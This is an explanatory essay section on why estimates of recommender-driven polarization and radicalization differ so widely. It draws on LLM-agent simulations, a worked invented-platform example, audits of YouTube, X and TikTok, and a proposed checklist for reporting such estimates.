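A simulation can run the same society of invented people with and without a recommender, which researchers cannot do with a real society. It can also change one part of the recommender at a time. Because it covers the whole society, it includes spillover that a trial on individual users would miss.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, simulated 100 users with language-model agents. Each agent had an opinion on remote work from −1 to +1 and a fixed level of stubbornness. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and the language model determined how each reader's opinion changed. Without recommendations, only an agent's connections, about five on average, read its posts. The recommender raised the number of readers to about nine, either by adding permanent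 connections before the simulation began or by showing each post to four additional agents.

The researchers measured polarization as the variance of opinions, which can be at most 1 on this scale. Polarization ended at 0.64 without recommendations and was higher with every type of recommender. The increase ranged from 0.05, when the recommender suggested new connections between agents with many shared contacts, to 0.12, when it chose additional readers partly for their similar opinions.

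But the recommender also nearly doubled the number of times agents read a post. To account for this, the researchers stopped each simulation once it reached the number of exposures in the version without recommendations, which took 113 steps on average. The increases then shrank from 0.05 to 0.04 and from 0.12 to 0.08, so part of the effect came from agents reading more rather than from whose posts they read. The remaining differences are uncertain because each version was run only 10 times and results varied considerably between runs.

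The simulation also leaves out the process Clementson describes. Its agents have no memory and never learn which posts attract readers, so the recommender cannot change what they write.

### When exposure to the other side drives people apart

*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) uses equations instead of language to model opinions. Opinions again run from −1 to +1, and "radicalization" means only that they move towards the ends of the scale. Simulated people influence others nearby and also see posts through a platform. The platform can favor opinions similar to the reader's, ignore opinions when selecting posts, or favor controversy by showing posts a set distance from the reader's own view.

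If people only move towards views close to their own, the platform that ignores opinions brings separate groups together, while the one that favors similar opinions keeps them apart. Araújo then added repulsion, so that people move away from any view that differs from theirs by at least 0.9. This reversed the order of the two platforms, with polarization reaching 0.98 on the one that ignores opinions and 0.66 on the one that favors similar opinions. It reached 0.89 on the platform that favors controversy.

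A simplified version explains the reversal. Once people have formed two equal camps at opinions *y* and −*y*, far enough apart to repel each other, the camps separate at this speed:

change in *y* per unit of time = 2 × λ × η × *p* × *y*

Here λ is the share of people's attention that goes to the platform, η is the strength of repulsion, and *p* is the share of posts in the feed that come from the other camp. With camps at 0.6 and −0.6, *p* is 50 percent on the platform that ignores opinions and 0.8 percent on the one that favors similar opinions, so the camps move apart about 60 times as fast on the first platform. At the settings Araújo used, they would reach the ends of the scale in about 2 units of time on the first platform and about 850 on the second. Favoring similar opinions only delays this outcome in the equation, since any exposure to the other camp pushes people outwards.

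This result depends on whether seeing opposing views pushes real people further away from them. Araújo calls that assumption contested and did not fit the model to data. In one field experiment that Araújo cites, Republicans became more conservative after following a bot that shared liberal posts for a month. In Levy's experiment on Facebook, by contrast, hostility fell slightly among people offered news from the other side. Laboratory studies have found little evidence of repulsion. One study of real social networks supports it, but that study concerned teenagers' taste in clothes.

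The language-model agents showed a similar tendency, although no rule required it. After reading a post from the opposing side, they moved further towards their own in 27 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the model. If real people do this less often, the simulation could exaggerate how much recommendations polarize them. With some models, the agents also drifted towards one side of the issue regardless of what they read.

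### What simulated people cannot establish

Neither simulation can establish whether a recommender harms real people, or how many. Both show what would happen if people behaved like the agents, and it is uncertain whether they do. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found similar patterns with several language models, but those models learned from overlapping text and could share the same mistakes. There is no known way to convert a rise of 0.08 in variance into changed beliefs or acts of violence, and 200 steps do not correspond to any number of days.

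Simulations are more useful for choosing what to measure. Based on Araújo's model, researchers could record how far apart people's views are before showing them opposing posts, to find out whether large differences repel them. They could also test simulated users against past experiments, for example by hiding toxic posts from them and checking whether their own posts become 25 to 30 percent less toxic, as real users' posts did on Twitter and Facebook.

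## Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Pappalardo and colleagues found that studies of radicalization often contradict one another because they use different data, platforms and methods. Even careful studies of the same platform can reach opposite conclusions. Whittaker and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations to automated accounts became more extreme, especially after the accounts had watched far-right videos. Ibrahim and colleagues, who also used automated accounts, found that YouTube's recommendations steered the accounts towards moderate videos.

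Results can differ this much even if nobody makes a mistake. An invented platform with a known answer shows how.

### A platform where the answer is 99

The platform has one million users, and each watches 1,000 videos a year. Ten thousand of them are seekers, who already hold extremist views and each find and watch 300 extreme videos. These videos do not change them. For everyone else, one view in 10,000 is of an extreme video that the person reached through a recommendation and would not otherwise have watched. That makes 99,000 such views a year. One in 1,000 of them converts the viewer to extremism, so the recommender converts 99 people a year.

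The table shows what researchers would correctly find with four methods, and the number of conversions that someone might wrongly infer.

| Method | Correct finding | Conversions someone might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets trained on extreme videos | 60% of their recommendations are extreme | 600,000 |
| Browsing panel | 0.31% of all views are of extreme videos | 3,099 |
| Bots that copy seekers' histories | Recommendations are less extreme than seekers' own choices | Fewer than zero |
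| Trial with 5,000 users in each group | No significant effect | Zero |

The 60 percent is an assumption about how the recommender treats an account that has watched little except extreme videos. The 600,000 figure assumes that everyone watches this way. An account that behaved like an ordinary user would reach about one extreme video for every 10,000 videos it watched. An early version of *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon et al., 2022) argues that audits with untrained accounts probably underestimate radicalization because they miss the effect of personalization. On the invented platform, audits with untrained accounts would underestimate what seekers see but be about right for the other 99 percent of users.

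Researchers with a panel would also find that seekers account for 97 percent of extreme views. They could correctly conclude that most extreme viewing has little to do with recommendations, but all 99 conversions come from the other 3 percent of views. Applying the 1 in 1,000 risk to every extreme view, including those by seekers, gives 3,099 conversions, about 31 times the true number. The estimate also depends on chance, because a panel of 1,000 people should include about ten seekers but could easily include five or fifteen, which would make the extreme share of views 0.16 or 0.46 percent.

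In the same panel, unsought exposure accounts for 0.01 percent of views, but the share of users exposed depends on how those 99,000 views are distributed. Nearly 10 percent of users are exposed if each view goes to a different person, but only 0.1 percent are if the views are concentrated on 1,000 people.

The bots' result would hold for people who seek out extreme videos, and the videos don't change these people. Bots with ordinary viewing histories would rarely come across one. If one in every 10,000 views were of an extreme video, a bot that watched 60 recommended videos would have about a 1 in 170 chance of reaching one.

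In the trial, researchers remove extreme recommendations for 5,000 users for a year and leave them in place for another 5,000. This prevents half a conversion on average. If nobody converts for other reasons, there is a 61 percent chance that the researchers see no conversions. By the rule of three, seeing none among the 5,000 users who kept the recommendations would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 600 conversions per million users, six times the true rate.

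Average attitudes would barely change, and the researchers would need about 79,000 people in each group to detect the conversions themselves. If one person in 1,000 also converted for unrelated reasons, the researchers would need about 1.7 million per group, more people than the platform has.

Researchers ran a trial of this kind during the 2020 US election. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that it cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70 percent, with no measurable effect on many outcomes. This is good evidence that removing such content for a few months does not have a large average effect. But the average user saw little of it to begin with, so a trial like this could easily miss harm to a small number of people.

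With the same rates and 200 million users, the recommender would convert about 20,000 people a year. A journalist could accurately report that number while the company replied, also accurately, that only one view in 10,000 was of an extreme video the viewer had not sought out.

### How far each choice can move a real estimate

The next table ranks nine reasons why real estimates differ, using one example of each. The factor is the larger number divided by the smaller.

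| Source of divergence | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Following YouTube's top suggestions would lower a heavy far-right viewer's average score from 0.20 to 0.07, but compared with no suggestions, they might raise it | Can reverse the sign |
| Outcome | The AfD's Facebook page had 420,000 followers, while German records show 759 arsons and assaults against refugees | 550 |
| Unit of count | In Chen and colleagues' panel, one video visit in 50,000 was a rabbit hole event ending at an extremist channel, but one person in 100 had one | 500 |
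| Population | Subscribers to extremist channels watched 14.6 minutes of their videos a week, and other viewers 0.04 | 365 |
| Definition of harmful | Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that unflagged vaccine-skeptical links did 46 times as much damage as links flagged as false | 46 |
| Curve shape | Multiplying the effect of one showing by 27 predicts a rise of 16.7 points in belief, but the actual rise was 1.2 | 14 |
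| Duration | A one-week effect of 2.1 degrees would become 14 degrees over a year if half of it took 30 days to fade | 7 |
| Spillover | Facebook's voting message produced 60,000 votes directly and 340,000 including friends | 6 |
| Platform and year | YouTube reported a 70 percent fall in viewing of borderline videos through recommendations in 2019 | 3 |

The ranking is rough because the factors for outcome, unit and population are too close to put in a firm order, and other examples could rearrange the smaller ones. The AfD example compares sympathizers with attacks, so it shows how far apart two meanings of "radicalized" can be, not how far apart the results of two studies are. The figure of 14 degrees depends on an assumed rate of fading.

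Small factors can also multiply into large ones. Two researchers with different assumptions about curve shape, duration and spillover could reach totals more than 500 times apart if all three differences raised the same researcher's total.

Two audits of X around the 2024 US presidential election both measured "amplification", but against different baselines. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,120 accounts controlled by a language model and compared each account's ranked feed with its chronological one. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared how often a given person's posts appeared to left- or right-leaning accounts with how often they appeared to politically balanced accounts.

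If a senator's posts made up 20 of every 1,000 posts X showed to all these accounts, but would have made up five of every 1,000 in their chronological feeds, X would have amplified the senator fourfold relative to the chronological feed and not at all relative to balanced accounts.

Morosini and colleagues' audit also shows how an average can hide differences between groups. Their accounts had 14 personas with different demographics and politics. Within each persona, the researchers varied the age, gender or location visible to X but kept the instructions for the account's behavior the same. Averaged over all personas, these changes mostly made no detectable difference to what X showed. Within individual personas, significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. Audits of different personas could therefore produce contradictory results.

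The measured effect of leaving Facebook depends on the outcome chosen. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election felt 0.060 standard deviations better than people who left for only the first week. Budak and colleagues cite other experiments in which leaving Facebook had no measurable effect on affective polarization in the United States but reduced polarization on issues. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left became less positive about members of other groups. A single "effect of Facebook" that combined these results would depend mainly on which outcomes it included.

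Data on sharing can mislead in a similar way because what people share differs from what they read. Budak and colleagues cite a US study of Facebook links in which fake news websites received 7.0 percent of clicks on links that had been publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5 percent in representative data. Studying only widely shared links would therefore nearly triple the apparent share of fake news.

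Spillover also affects companies' own experiments. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports that on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, users who received a new feature influenced users in the control group by sharing videos with them, which made the feature's effect look smaller than it was. Kuaishou's engineers responded by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same version.

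### Opposite answers from the same data

Researchers who agree on everything in the table can still reach different results because they analyze the data differently. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok was quietly hiding one side's videos on contested topics such as Donald Trump and Israel and Palestine. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour in April 2026, for a total of 556,946 records.

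The researchers first treated every hourly record as independent evidence, much as some earlier studies had. For Israel and Palestine, the two sides' views per follower differed by an amount that chance would produce less than once in 10<sup>140</sup> tries. The researchers then gave each account a single value and compared the 25 accounts that had posted on the topic. The difference was 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, and chance would produce one at least that large about 81 percent of the time.

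The results conflict because a video's view count barely changes from one hour to the next, so another hourly record adds almost no information. To test both methods, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly shuffled the accounts' political labels 3,000 times, which removed any real difference between the sides. The hourly method still found a significant difference in 95 percent of the shuffles, compared with 4 percent for the account method. Chandio and Nithyanand's comparison of thousands of videos from the same 52 viewers has a similar weakness.

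Ibrahim and Girmay also ran 24 defensible versions of the analysis. Nineteen gave significant results, some favoring one side and some the other. A researcher who ran only one version could have reported either answer in good faith.

With so few accounts, the study could rule out only differences larger than about 0.5 on the scale. View counts also reflect what audiences choose to watch, so they are not enough on their own to determine what TikTok's recommender did.

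### Disagreements about words and about facts

Many disputes disappear once both sides state their question in full, because they are often answering different questions. Their questions may differ in the unit, the baseline, the outcome, what counts as harmful, the population, the platform or the year. On the invented platform, "0.01 percent of views" and "10 percent of users" can describe the same 99,000 views. Similarly, a result for heavy users in 2019 does not contradict a different result for average users in 2026.

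Even if researchers used the same definitions, they would still disagree, most importantly about how likely one view is to convert someone. If the risk on the invented platform were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the recommender would convert about one person a year instead of 99. The audit, the panel and the bots would give the same results, and the trial would almost certainly still find nothing. No real study has measured this risk for violent extremism.

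Researchers also disagree about where seekers come from. Suppose a tenth of the seekers on the invented platform became extremists five years ago because of recommendations. This year's data would look the same as if none had, but this year's figure would leave out 1,000 people the recommender had converted.

Removing a cause may not undo its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still know the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. The effects of a recommender could also persist after it is switched off, as Gauthier and colleagues' results on X suggest but do not prove.

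Much of the dispute between Budak and colleagues and Bak-Coleman and colleagues is about how far to generalize from the same trials. Budak and colleagues argue that large effects of algorithms on public attitudes remain unproven. They cite Guess and colleagues' trial of chronological feeds, but accept that a longer trial might give a different result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that trials on individuals leave out effects that build up over years or spread between people. Their argument, like Clementson's similar one, does not show that these effects are large.

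Budak and colleagues think questions about social media's total effect on society are probably unanswerable, as they are for television. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are more optimistic about combining experiments, observational data and simulations, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. They want researchers to focus on how particular platform features produce particular effects, which would help regulators even if nobody could calculate social media's total effect to date.

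### What an estimate should state

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use health records to estimate a treatment's effect without a trial. One solution is to describe the trial they would ideally have run, called the target trial, and explain how their data approximate it. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues) provides a 21-item checklist for reporting such studies. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, 70 percent of which had at least one bias that better design could have avoided.

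The checklist covers treatments given to separate individuals, so an estimate for a recommender also has to account for spillover, where one person's exposure affects other people. Audits need to report further details. Mosnar and colleagues found that earlier TikTok audits had left out basic information, such as how long accounts watched each video in some tests. They also point out that if auditors don't publish the recommended videos, nobody can tell later whether the recommender changed or only the available content did.

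Combining this guidance with the problems above gives a short list of what an estimate should state:

- **People and period:** the platform, country, dates and kinds of users, including how many are heavy viewers.
- **Exposure:** what counts as harmful, whether the unit is an item shown, an item watched or time spent, and how unevenly exposure is spread.
- **Baseline:** what people would see instead, such as a chronological feed or the same feed without extreme videos.
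- **Outcome:** how large a change counts as harm, when researchers measured it, and whether the total counts new cases over a period or everyone affected at one time.
- **Size:** both an absolute and a relative effect, as Cashin and colleagues recommend, with a range. On the invented platform, the absolute effect is 99 conversions per million users a year.
- **Assumptions:** the shape of the dose-response curve, how quickly effects fade, how much they spread to other people, and which numbers come from a different study.
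- **Analysis:** how many independent people or accounts the result rests on, the smallest effect the study could have detected, and the results of other reasonable analyses, as Ibrahim and Girmay recommend for audits.
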